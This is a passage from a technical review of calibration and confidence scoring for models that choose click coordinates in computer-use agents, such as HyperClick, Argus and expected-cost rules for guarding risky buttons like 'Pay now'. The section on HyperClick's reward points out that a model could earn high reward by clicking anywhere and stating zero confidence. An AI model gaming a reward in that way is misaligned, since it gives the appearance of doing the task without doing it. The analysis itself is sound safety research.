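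Dilution by non-coordinate tokens could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. *HyperClick* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability of the coordinate tokens for several general-purpose and GUI-specific models on ScreenSpot-Pro, and also asked the models to state their confidence. Both confidence measures exceeded the models' accuracy.

The same study reports how often clicks hit their target when the model's stated confidence reached various cut-offs. It calls this figure average precision, a term from object detection, but it appears to be a plain hit rate. The UI-TARS models followed instructions poorly, so the testers asked for the click first and for a confidence between 0 and 1 in a second turn.

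| Model | Hit rate, all clicks | Confidence at least 0.50 | At least 0.90 | At least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 13.0% | 13.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% | 24.9% | 24.8% | 24.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 38.3% | 29.5% | 28.8% | 30.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.2% | 37.6% | 37.5% | 40.4% |

If these models were calibrated, at least 95% of the clicks in the last column would hit. None of the seven existing models in the test got above 41%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.95 made no difference, so an agent that used the model's stated confidence to guard a payment would gain nothing from a stricter threshold. MiMo-VL-7B did worse above every cut-off than overall, although different prompts or different handling of unreadable answers could explain this. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stated confidence works better in some newer commercial models.

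### Refitting scores to hit rates

The cheaper of two remedies leaves the model alone and corrects its scores afterwards. Isotonic regression replaces each raw score with the hit rate of clicks that had similar scores. A developer runs the model on labelled screenshots that played no part in its training, then looks for a function f that never decreases as the score rises. Among all such functions, isotonic regression picks the one with the smallest squared error:

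minimise Σ (f(sᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is the raw score of click i, and yᵢ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The method assumes only that the chance of a hit never falls as the score rises. It also works for scores that aren't probabilities, such as PACE, which is a negative entropy. Li, Wu and Meng note that PACE needs a separate step of this kind before it can be read as a probability.

The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, is simple enough to do by hand. It sorts the clicks by score and starts with each click's own outcome, 1 or 0. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm merges the two groups and gives them their average. It stops when the values no longer decrease anywhere. For eight labelled clicks, the result might be:

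| Raw score | Outcome | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Miss | 0 |
| 0.62 | Hit | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | Miss | 0.33 |
| 0.78 | Miss | 0.33 |
| 0.84 | Hit | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | Hit | 0.67 |
| 0.94 | Miss | 0.67 |
| 0.97 | Hit | 1 |

A new click with a raw score of 0.90 now gets a probability of 0.67, but one with a raw score of 0.97 gets a probability of 1, based on a single hit. An agent would treat that second click as certain even if it might land on "Pay now". This is an extreme case of overfitting. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that isotonic regression is especially prone to overfitting when there are few labelled examples.

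More data solves the problem, but slowly. *UCCI* (2026), a paper on choosing between cheap and expensive language models, derives an upper bound on ECE that shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes eight times as many examples. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that, for binary outcomes such as hit or miss, isotonic regression controls ECE as the data grow. Platt scaling, a common alternative that fits an S-shaped curve, lacks this guarantee.

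*When to Act* (2026) used isotonic regression to recalibrate a model that predicts a person's next action so that a robot can help. This reduced the model's ECE from 0.403 to 0.039 and left its accuracy of about 40% almost unchanged. Before recalibration, both figures were not far from those of a grounding model on ScreenSpot-Pro.

Refitting can lower ECE without making an agent better at spotting its bad clicks. The fitted function can create ties between clicks but never reverses their order, as *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (2026) points out for protein predictions. In the table above, the miss at 0.94 still ranks level with or above six of the other seven clicks. If the raw score can't separate hits from misses, refitting will give most clicks a probability near the overall hit rate. That probability is more accurate than 0.94, and a value near one half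 would correctly stop an agent from paying a bill, but it doesn't identify which clicks are hits.

Refitting also depends on the labelled screens resembling the ones the agent will use. MAI-UI-8B's average score is about 0.94 on both benchmarks, but its hit rate is 49% on professional software and 95% on ordinary screens. If the labelled clicks came equally from both, a click with a typical score would get a probability of about 0.72, which is far too high for the first and too low for the second. No function of that score alone can be right for both, so the agent would need a separate fit for each kind of screen, or a score that varies more with difficulty. The AlphaFold study tests for this problem by applying a fitted function unchanged to a new set of proteins and comparing it with functions refitted on 5 to 90 labelled examples from that set. An equivalent test on clicks would show how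 many labelled screens a new application requires.

Kumar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for clicks. They refitted every score in their comparison on a fifth of each benchmark and measured expected calibration error (ECE) on the rest. Even after refitting, density scores had an ECE above 0.40 in several OSWorld-G cases where the model's accuracy was low. These scores measure how far a click's hidden state is from those of correct clicks. They occasionally take extreme values, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that such scores are harder to calibrate on small samples.

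Sample size probably does not fully explain this result. The labelled clicks and the test clicks were random samples from the same benchmark, so their hit rates should be close. Giving every test click the hit rate of the labelled clicks would therefore give an ECE near zero. A refitted score with an ECE 0.40 higher than that suggests a fault in the fitting, perhaps in how it handles extreme values. The practical damage is limited, because none of the affected scores ranked clicks best among the density scores for its model and benchmark. But the result is a good reason to check a refitted score on another set of labelled clicks before using it.

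### Training a model to state its confidence

In HyperClick, Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL to write a confidence score between 0 and 1, to three decimal places, after the coordinates of each click.

The training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each instruction, a set of rules gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

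R = R_format + R_correctness + R_confidence

The format reward is for writing the answer in the required layout. The correctness reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The confidence reward depends on the gap between the stated confidence, c, and a target value, t:

R_confidence = 1 − (c − t)²

The squared gap is a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. The target value is zero outside the button. Inside, it follows a bell-shaped Gaussian curve:

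t = exp(−½ × [(d_x/σ_x)² + (d_y/σ_y)²])

Here d_x and d_y are the click's horizontal and vertical distances from the button's centre. In the main version of HyperClick, σ_x is a quarter of the button's width and σ_y a quarter of its height. The target value is therefore 1 at the centre, 0.61 halfway from the centre to a side, 0.14 just inside the middle of a side and 0.02 just inside a corner.

The table shows the total reward for several answers, assuming that correct formatting earns 1.

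| Click | Stated confidence | Target value | Correctness reward | Confidence reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the button | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Just inside the left side | 0.95 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.34 | 2.34 |
| Just inside the left side | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Outside the button | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Outside the button | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

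The confidence reward is lowest for a confident miss, but a miss with low confidence earns nearly the full reward. A model trained on this reward alone could therefore score well by clicking anywhere and stating a confidence of zero. In the current version of the paper, training on the confidence reward alone cut accuracy to 2.1%. An earlier version reported 48.0% for what it described as the same setting. Based on the reward formula, we would expect the lower figure.

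### How well HyperClick works

On ScreenSpot-Pro, HyperClick-7B had an ECE of 0.249, compared with 0.481, 0.589 and 0.631 for three baseline models. That is a clear improvement, but its stated confidence is still off by about 25 percentage points on average.

Some of the improvement probably comes from more accurate clicking. HyperClick-7B hit 48.2% of the targets, compared with a published 26.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before this training. If an overconfident model's hit rate rises by 21 points and its confidence scores stay the same, its ECE falls by 0.21 even though it has not become better at estimating its own accuracy.

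The hit rates at different confidence cut-offs are better evidence that the training made the model's stated confidence somewhat informative about its errors. HyperClick-7B hit the target on 48.2% of all clicks, 61.3% of those with a stated confidence of at least 0.50, 71.2% at the 0.90 cut-off and 78.7% at 0.95. The 3B model's hit rate was 41.3% for all clicks and 70.6%, 78.0% and 78.0% at the same cut-offs. No other model in the test showed nearly as large an increase.

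These results don't fully test abstention, because the paper does not report how many clicks pass each cut-off. The 7B model hit 48.2% of all targets, and 78.7% of the clicks that passed the strictest cut-off were hits, so at most 61% of all clicks can have passed it. The true share could be much lower. Even at that cut-off, more than one in five executed clicks would miss, which is far too many for a payment button.

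The model's stated confidence also varies for the same click. Zhang, Fu and colleagues fixed the coordinates and had the model write its confidence eight times at a temperature of 1.0. They describe the variance, about 0.019 for the 7B model, as low, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.14, enough to move a click's confidence from 0.95 to 0.81, below a threshold of 0.90. Their main tests used a temperature of zero, at which the model gives the same number each time, but the sampling shows that it could easily have given a different one.

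### Why HyperClick's confidence is not a hit probability

A click just inside the edge of a button activates it as surely as a click in the centre, yet HyperClick's target value for it is only 0.14. Zhang, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the stated confidence is not meant as an absolute probability. The size of the discrepancy follows from the reward. The stated confidence that earns the most on average is the expected target value:

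best c = P(hit) × average target value among hits

Suppose a model's clicks always land on the button but are spread evenly over it, and the model can't predict where on the button each click will fall. The average target value is then 0.36, so the model maximizes its reward by outputting a confidence of 0.36, even though it never misses. It would have learned its task perfectly and would have an ECE of 0.64. Part of HyperClick's remaining calibration error may come from this mismatch between the target value and the hit rate.

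The mismatch can't explain the overconfidence at the top of the scale. The target value among hits averages at most 1, so the best stated confidence is never higher than the hit probability. A perfectly trained HyperClick would therefore hit at least 95% of the time when it stated 0.95 or more, but the real one hit 78.7% of the time.

The target value depends only on the click's relative position within the button, not on what is next to it. Lower scores near the edge could be justified when a click lands just inside "Review details", beside "Pay now", because a small error in converting coordinates could push it over the border. But a click 20 pixels from the end of a 400-pixel text field also gets a low target value, even if the field is surrounded by blank space. The low score is also ambiguous, because 0.14 could mean a certain hit near the edge or a probable miss. Isotonic regression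 can't separate these cases, because it would give both clicks the same probability.

A simpler target value would avoid this problem. If t is 1 anywhere inside the button and 0 outside, the best confidence to state is exactly the hit probability. Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained a version with this target, and it reached 47.7% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the Gaussian target. The difference is about eight of the benchmark's 1,581 clicks, well within sampling error. A narrower Gaussian, with σ equal to a sixth of the button's size, did worse, at 45.7%.

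Those ablations report accuracy but not ECE, so they don't show whether the Gaussian target makes confidence more or less reliable, or how the confidence reward affects calibration. Removing that reward and keeping the correctness reward gave an accuracy of 47.7%. For guarding high-stakes clicks, the simpler target looks like the better choice unless a direct comparison shows otherwise, since its output has a clear meaning and it reduces accuracy little or not at all.

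Little later work seems to train grounding models specifically for calibration. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) instead uses confidence in training to improve accuracy without labelled screenshots. In its basic method, the model proposes several clicks, and the one with the most confident coordinate tokens is treated as correct. The other clicks earn a reward if they are close to it. When the most confident click is wrong, this teaches the model to repeat the error, so the paper also proposes a variant that drops the reward for nearby clicks and learns only from distant ones. Either kind of training can change how confidence relates to accuracy, so a developer would then have to refit any earlier isotonic correction on new labelled clicks.

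## Choosing a confidence score for a given model

A confidence score that reliably ranks one model's correct clicks above its wrong ones can do little better than chance on another model, so the score with the best published AUROC may be a poor choice for a given model. The Argus comparison by Kumar and colleagues tests how well a score chosen on one model or benchmark works on others.

### How Argus compares scores

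Argus covers 27 scores across 16 pairings of four open-weight models with four benchmarks. For each example, Kumar and colleagues collected one ordinary prediction and eleven repeated ones, some with the instruction reworded or the screenshot altered by stronger colours, added noise or heavier compression. Some scores use token probabilities, hidden states or attention (the weights that determine which parts of the input a model draws on). Others use the model's stated confidence or the agreement among predictions, and a few combine agreement with probability. The published AUROCs are averages over 50 random splits, each using a fifth of the examples for training and the rest for testing.

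Most of these scores can't be computed for commercial models. OpenAI has withdrawn token probabilities from its reasoning models, Anthropic has never offered them, and Google switched them off for Gemini 3. None of the three companies gives access to hidden states or attention. Kumar and colleagues tested the eight remaining scores, which need only the model's written answers, on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

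### Open-weight models

Scores based on hidden states had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 16 open-weight combinations. Each cell of the table below gives the AUROC of SAPLMA, the neural-network probe, followed by the highest AUROC among the 22 scores that don't use hidden states.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.817 / 0.764 | 0.883 / 0.873 | 0.779 / 0.785 | 0.806 / 0.816 |
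| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.764 / 0.751 | 0.889 / 0.806 | 0.823 / 0.792 | 0.834 / 0.791 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.762 / 0.842 | 0.877 / 0.837 | 0.856 / 0.799 | 0.804 / 0.825 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 0.843 / 0.738 | 0.881 / 0.780 | 0.800 / 0.729 | 0.796 / 0.699 |

The comparison favours the second number because it is the best of 22, chosen after the results were known. SAPLMA is still ahead in 12 of the 16 cells. Always using SAPLMA would lose at most 0.021 against the best of all 27 scores, except for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on ScreenSpot-v2, where the loss is 0.080.

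Other scores are less consistent. CoCoA, which combines the probability of the answer with the share of randomly sampled predictions that land near it, had an AUROC of 0.865 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro but 0.509, close to chance, for the 72B model. The probe probably avoids such drops because it learns from labelled clicks by the model it scores, whereas CoCoA uses a fixed formula that works only if the model's probabilities and the variation among its samples indicate whether a click is correct.

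Among scores based on hidden states, the evidence supports trained probes and relative Mahalanobis distance, but not the group as a whole. The plain Mahalanobis score, a density score based on the distance between hidden states, had AUROCs between 0.386 and 0.581. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a background distance, had AUROCs between 0.681 and 0.863. The weak versions lower the group average. According to a caption in the paper, hidden-state methods win most combinations on average, but in the numbers below it, they rank first in only one of 16.

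Small performance gaps between good confidence scores don't matter much. Kumar and colleagues give an interval of 0.887 to 0.891 for SAPLMA with Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro, but it reflects only the variation among 50 splits of the same examples. A standard formula for about 1,265 independent test clicks gives an interval of roughly 0.02 on either side. SAPLMA and the simpler probe SEP usually differ by less than 0.02, which is a weak reason to prefer one.

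Averaging two scores is an easy way to hedge against choosing the wrong one. The averages that Kumar and colleagues tried beat the best single score in 19 of 64 tests on open-weight models and 10 of 36 on commercial models. This is a demanding comparison, because a developer doesn't know in advance which single score will be best, but the results give no reason to expect an average to beat a good probe.

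### What carries over

Kumar and colleagues ranked the scores by AUROC within each combination and used Spearman's correlation to measure how similar the rankings were. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Rankings compared | Pairs | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same open model, different benchmarks | 24 | 0.79 |
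| Different open models, same benchmark | 24 | 0.69 |
| All open-weight combinations | 120 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B and a commercial model, same benchmark | 12 | 0.08 |
| All commercial combinations | 66 | 0.127 |

The highest correlation, 0.969, was for POINTS-GUI-G-8B on OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro. A developer who knows which scores work best for an open model on one kind of software can therefore expect a similar ranking on another. This applies to types of score but not to an individual trained probe, because Argus retrained its probes for each benchmark.

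The ranking of the scores on the open model hardly carries over to the commercial ones. The mean correlation is 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.37, which is consistent with no relationship or a modest one. Rankings of the same eight scores had a mean correlation of 0.616 between open models, so the small number of scores doesn't explain the drop.

The correlation also varied widely around the average. It was 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on UI-Vision but −0.76 for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-G, where the scores that did best on the open model tended to do worst on GPT-5.4. All twelve comparisons use Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the open model, and another open model might have matched the commercial models better. But a developer can't tell beforehand whether an open model's results will carry over to a commercial model, so testing on the open model can't replace testing on the commercial one.

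### Commercial models

For every commercial model, the best score was either CCP or stated confidence. CCP is the share of random predictions that land within 50 pixels of the ordinary click. The model gives its stated confidence either with the click or in a second step.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | CCP, 0.798 | CCP, 0.735 | Stated (second step), 0.770 | Stated (with click), 0.723 |
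| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stated (second step), 0.648 | CCP, 0.731 | CCP, 0.616 | CCP, 0.651 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stated (with click), 0.966 | Stated (second step), 0.856 | Stated (with click), 0.880 | CCP, 0.791 |

Outside the Gemini row, these results are mediocre. The best AUROC for GPT-5.4 is always below 0.80, and three of the four best values for Sonnet are below 0.66. Choosing the wrong confidence score can lower AUROC substantially. On ScreenSpot-v2, the confidence GPT-5.4 stated with its click had an AUROC of 0.556, compared with 0.798 for CCP.

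Gemini's AUROC of 0.966 is the highest in the comparison, yet the model hit only 44.7% of the targets on that benchmark, the easiest of the four. Figures in the paper's appendices suggest that both numbers arose because Gemini often answered in the wrong format. It would be very odd for a model to be unable to find ordinary buttons but able to detect almost all of its misses.

The appendix on this result covers 273 scored examples from a set of 300. In Argus a higher score means a higher risk of a miss, and Gemini's clicks fall into two groups:

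| Group | Clicks | Mean risk score | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 125 | 0.059 | 95.2% |
| High risk | 148 | 1.000 | 2.0% |

The two groups contain about 119 and 3 hits, for a total of 122 out of 273. That is 44.7%, which matches Gemini's published accuracy. So Gemini was excellent at finding buttons in one group of examples and failed almost completely in the other. This split also accounts for the AUROC, because a score with only two values, one for each group, would reach 0.968 on these clicks. Finer differences in Gemini's confidence therefore contributed nothing measurable.

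A risk of 1.000 corresponds to a stated confidence of zero, and Gemini is unlikely to have given zero confidence to more than half of its clicks on ordinary buttons. According to another appendix, Gemini left out the confidence on about half of its calls. If the software had dropped those examples, far fewer than 273 would probably have had a score, so it seems more likely that the software filled in the missing values as maximum risk.

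The misses may come from the same answers. Argus asked for fractions of the screen, but Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection* page shows Gemini giving box coordinates on a scale of 0 to 1,000, with y before x. If Gemini sometimes wrote fractions but put y first, the parser would have accepted them and clicked with x and y swapped. Nearly all such clicks would miss, because the swapped point is close to the intended one only when the two fractions are almost equal.

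Other tests show that the coordinate format can have effects this large. *PointerBench* (2026), a benchmark of precise clicking, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview an average of 0.2 out of 100 when it scores the model's coordinates without converting them. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the open model Qwen3-VL located objects in photographs correctly 59.5% of the time with coordinates on a scale of 0 to 999 and 20.0% with coordinates in pixels.

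None of this proves the explanation for Argus. Kumar and colleagues considered whether the 0.966 was an artefact and concluded that Gemini's stated confidence was informative, but their appendix doesn't discuss the missing values in that context. They have released the raw responses, so anyone could settle the question by counting how many of the 148 high-risk answers lack a stated confidence.

If the explanation is right, the 0.966 mostly measures how well a missing field reveals a malformed answer, which a format check could detect without a confidence score. For a user worried about "Pay now", the relevant clicks are the 125 in the low-risk group, about six of which missed. The published figures don't show whether Gemini's confidence scores were lower for those six.

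Sonnet's results also look suspicious. Its accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 was 45.2%, about half of GPT-5.4's, but on *PointerBench* it scored 72.2 against GPT-5.4's 46.2. Agreement among its random predictions had an AUROC of 0.507 on ScreenSpot-v2. A consistent conversion error might produce that result, since it would shift all the predictions together. The paper reports no such error beyond occasional answers in pixels, so this explanation is only a guess for Sonnet.

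### Detecting a miss and ranking its severity

AUROC treats all misses alike. Argus also tests whether a score can tell a small miss from a large one. It measures the distance from the click to the target's centre and divides by the square root of the target's area:

d = distance / √(width × height)

The test then uses only the misses. It removes them one by one, from highest uncertainty score to lowest, and tracks the average of log(1 + d) among those that remain. With a good score, the largest misses are removed first, so the average falls quickly. AUSE is the gap between the curve of these averages and the curve for a perfect ordering, so lower is better.

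The same score ranked first on both AUROC and AUSE in only 2 of the 16 open-weight combinations. This slightly overstates the conflict between the two metrics, because some of the scores are near-duplicates. In three other combinations, the two top scores belonged to the same group. But hidden-state scores ranked first in 13 combinations on AUROC and only 4 on AUSE, where scores that use repeated predictions ranked first in 11.

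The probes' training labels probably explain much of this, because a miss by 20 pixels gets the same label as a miss by 2,000. Repeated predictions contain information about distance, because a model that cannot locate the target tends to scatter its clicks widely. For commercial models, the winners matched in 9 of 12 combinations, but with only eight scores to choose from, they are more likely to match by chance.

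A click's distance from its target is a poor measure of the harm it does. Suppose the target, "Review details", is 200 pixels wide and 40 high, and the centre of "Pay now" is 210 pixels from the target's centre. A click on the centre of "Pay now" has a d of 2.3, while a click on blank space 1,000 pixels away has a d of 11.2, so Argus scores the harmless click as the far worse miss. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) proposes grading clicks by their effects instead. Until such grades are available for training and testing, a developer guarding high-stakes controls should choose the confidence score by AUROC rather than AUSE, because with payments it usually matters whether a click hits its target, not how far it misses by.

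### Conformal click disks

An uncertainty score can also be converted into an area on the screen. Argus draws a circle, called a conformal click disk, around the predicted click and sizes it to contain the target's centre 90% of the time. The developer runs the model on labelled screenshots, measures the distance from each click to the centre of its target, and uses roughly the 90th percentile of those distances as the radius. The 90% rate holds on average over many clicks, if new screens resemble the labelled ones.

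The resulting circles are large. With the fixed-radius method, the radius ranged from 132 to 269 pixels for the open-weight models on ScreenSpot-v2 and from 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. A centred circle with a radius of 833 pixels covers about a quarter of a 3,840 by 2,160 pixel screen. One with a radius of 1,547 pixels extends past the top and bottom and covers almost three quarters of the screen.

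Such a disk is useless as a safety zone. An agent that refused to click whenever a delete or pay button lay inside it would refuse on almost any screen with such a button, so it would be simpler to have the agent ask whenever a dangerous button is visible. The disk also measures something different from what a user would ask about. The software has the exact coordinates of the click but not the location of the intended target, and a circle that covers dozens of controls does little to narrow down that location.

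The size of the disks follows from the models' accuracy. All four open-weight models hit 58% of their targets or fewer on ScreenSpot-Pro, so the 90th-percentile distance from click to target center comes from a miss, and the radius has to be large enough to reach the target from a badly wrong click. If a model hit more than 90%, that distance would come from a hit and be at most half the target's diagonal. *GroundAnything* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than Argus, at 93.17% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so its disks there should be far smaller, perhaps small enough to be useful.

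Kumar and colleagues also tried disks that shrink when the model is confident and grow when it is not. Their abstract claims that these reduce the radius by 40–60% when the underlying score is calibrated. The four examples in the text show less:

| Model and benchmark | Fixed radius | Adjusted radius | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, OSWorld-G | 743 px | 481 px | 35% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,469 px | 1,076 px | 27% |
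| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld-G | 837 px | 620 px | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,124 px | 900 px | 20% |

The larger figure may hold for other combinations, but the appendix the paper cites for its full disk results describes a different method and gives no radii. A reduction of 20–35% is better supported. Even in the second example, a disk with the average radius of 1,076 pixels would cover about 44% of a 3,840 by 2,160 screen.

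Coverage can also fall short. For Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, fixed disks meant to cover 95%, 90% and 80% of targets covered 92.6%, 88.4% and 79.5%. Kumar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to differences between the labelled and test examples. Their published formula also omits the usual correction for small samples, which could contribute. They recommend starting with fixed disks, or with a more conservative variant that covered 3 to 5 percentage points more than intended, and using adjusted disks only after checking coverage.

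### A selection procedure

For any model, the developer first needs labelled clicks from the software the agent will use, made with the same prompt and image size. The number of misses matters more than the total number of clicks. A model that hits 93% of its targets misses only about 21 times in 300 clicks, and with so few misses, a measured AUROC of 0.75 is uncertain by about 0.1 either way.

For a model with visible internals:

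1. Train a probe such as SAPLMA or SEP on part of the labelled clicks. On ScreenSpot-Pro, about 158 were enough. SAPLMA's AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 0.888 with that many and 0.889 with twice as many.
2. Compare it on the remaining clicks with relative Mahalanobis distance and CoCoA-1MCA, a variant of CoCoA that held up better on the 72B model. Where the model's coordinate format allows it, include PACE, the digit-based score by Li, Wu and Meng.
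3. Keep the probe unless another score is clearly better, and check the hit rate among the most confident clicks as well as the AUROC.
4. For new software, keep the same kind of score but retrain and retest it. For a new model, repeat the whole comparison.

For a model with closed internals:

1. Request coordinates in the format and order that the provider documents, and confirm on easy screens that the model hits nearly all targets. Otherwise the comparison will mostly measure format errors.
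2. Reject any answer that lacks a confidence or has malformed coordinates, and count these answers separately instead of giving them a confidence of zero.
3. Compare CCP and both forms of stated confidence on the labelled clicks, plus the other five scores if the budget allows. Results from an open model can't replace this test.
4. Repeat it for each kind of software and each new version of the model, since the winner changed between benchmarks for all three commercial models.

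If a model's best confidence score has an AUROC of around 0.65, as Sonnet's did on three benchmarks, the agent should not use it to decide on high-stakes clicks. Even with better scores, Kumar and colleagues advise against automatically approving high-confidence clicks in irreversible financial, medical or file-deletion tasks.

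## Weighing what a wrong click would do

An agent deciding whether to click has to combine the chance of each mistake with the damage it would cause, because a confidence score doesn't measure damage. A 5% chance of a miss is acceptable among the links on a help page but far too high next to a button that deletes a mailbox.

### The expected-cost rule

For each element j that the click might hit, let p_j be the probability of hitting it and d_j the damage if that happens. The expected damage of the click is:

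D = Σ p_j × d_j

The agent clicks if D is less than the effort of the easiest useful check. Otherwise it runs that check. Damage and effort need a common unit, such as minutes of the user's time.

Suppose an agent in a mail program wants to click "Archive", which is next to "Delete forever". It has a 95% chance of hitting "Archive", a 4% chance of hitting "Delete forever" and a 1% chance of hitting blank space. Assume that a wrong deletion takes up 500 minutes of the user's time, a question takes half a minute, a click on blank space wastes a tenth of a minute, and taking a message back out of the archive takes half a minute. The table compares this click with the reverse case, in which the agent wants "Delete forever" and might hit "Archive".

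| Intended button | Hits "Archive" | Hits "Delete forever" | Hits blank space | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 95% × 0 | 4% × 500 min | 1% × 0.1 min | 20 min |
| Delete forever | 4% × 0.5 min | 95% × 0 | 1% × 0.1 min | 0.02 min |

In the first case, the expected damage from clicking is forty times the damage from asking. If we ignore the chance of hitting blank space, the agent should ask whenever the chance of hitting "Delete forever" exceeds 0.5/500, or 0.1%. In the second case, a miss does so little damage that the agent has no reason to ask about its aim.

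The hit rate is 95% in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the neighbouring button. A safeguard that checks only the intended control would stop the second click and allow the first, even though a misclick would do more harm in the first case. Harmless targets do sometimes have worse neighbours. *RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark of risks in computer use, describes agents that try to close a pop-up with its "X" and hit the advertisement instead. *SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of agent failures, cites a shopping task in which an agent aimed at a product category and clicked a nearby "favorite" icon.

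Clicking the button the agent intended can also do damage if the agent misunderstood the instruction. The zeros in the table assume that the user wanted that button clicked. If there is a 2% chance that the user never wanted the message deleted, the expected damage in the second case rises by 95% × 2% × 500, or 9.5 minutes, and asking the user becomes worthwhile.

A check is useful only if it reduces the expected damage by more time than it takes. Suppose an enlarged second look takes 0.1 minutes and cuts the chance of hitting "Delete forever" from 4% to 1%. That saves 15 minutes of expected damage, but the remaining 5 minutes are still ten times the 0.5 minutes a question takes. Unless the second look can bring the chance below 0.1%, the agent might as well ask the user right away. The question also has to show where the click will land, because a "yes" to "Shall I archive this?" won't correct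 a misplaced click.

The damage estimate can be rough. If asking the user takes half a minute and a click has a 4% chance of hitting "Delete forever", asking is worthwhile when a wrong deletion would lose the user more than 0.5/0.04, or 12.5 minutes. Losses of 50 minutes and 5,000 minutes are both above that threshold, so the agent should ask in either case. Knowing that a control is high-stakes is often enough to decide.

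### From character recognition to software assistants

The rule goes back to machines that read printed characters. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and a machine could reject these instead of guessing. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, weighted each decision by its consequences and minimised the expected risk. Highleyman (1962) assigned a separate loss to each possible confusion and credited the general solution to Chow. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) relates the error rate to the rejection rate.

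The best-known version, Chow's rule, gives every error the same cost. If the most likely answer has probability p, an error costs e and a rejection costs r, then answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × e. The machine should answer only if:

1 − p < r/e

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that abstaining must be penalized more than a correct answer and less than an error. If asking were penalized more than the worst possible wrong click, an agent would never ask.

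*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) extends the rule to two classes whose errors cause different losses. When both kinds of rejection cause the same loss and correct answers cause none, the threshold for each error is the loss from rejecting divided by the loss from that error. If rejecting loses half a minute and the error loses 500 minutes, the threshold is 0.1%, the same as above.

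Hu assumes that the probabilities are known exactly but concedes that this may never be true in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study that classified remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. This is a serious concern for clicks because grounding models are overconfident on difficult screens. The study proposes a separate threshold for each class. For clicks, that would mean separate thresholds for delete, send and pay buttons, set on labelled data.

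In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied similar reasoning to software that acts on a user's behalf. His system, LookOut, read incoming messages in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes: acting or not acting, when the user does or does not want the action. Setting the expected values of acting and not acting equal gives the probability above which the system should act:

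p* = L / (L + B)

Here L is the value lost by an unwanted action, and B is the value gained by a wanted one. Asking is a third option, usually worse than acting when the action is wanted and better when it is unwanted. This creates two thresholds, and the system does nothing below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one.

The upper threshold applies to the "Archive" click. Asking wastes half a minute if the click is right and saves 499.5 minutes if it would hit "Delete forever". The threshold is therefore 499.5/(499.5 + 0.5), or 0.999, which again allows a 0.1% chance of deletion. Horvitz applied this calculation to uncertainty about what the user wanted, but it works the same way for uncertainty about what the agent will click.

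The formula for computer use in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) weights an action's delay, money spent and text processed, then adds the probability of an irrecoverable effect multiplied by a single penalty. That penalty is the same for losing a draft as for losing a mailbox, so Highleyman's separate losses are a better model for guarding clicks.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an earlier finding that web-agent benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. Such scores can't show whether an agent sensibly weighs the damage a wrong click could do.

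### A probability for each neighbour

The confidence scores covered so far estimate one number, the chance of hitting the target, but the rule needs a probability for every element. A cautious shortcut is to assume that every miss lands on the worst control:

D ≤ (1 − p) × d_max

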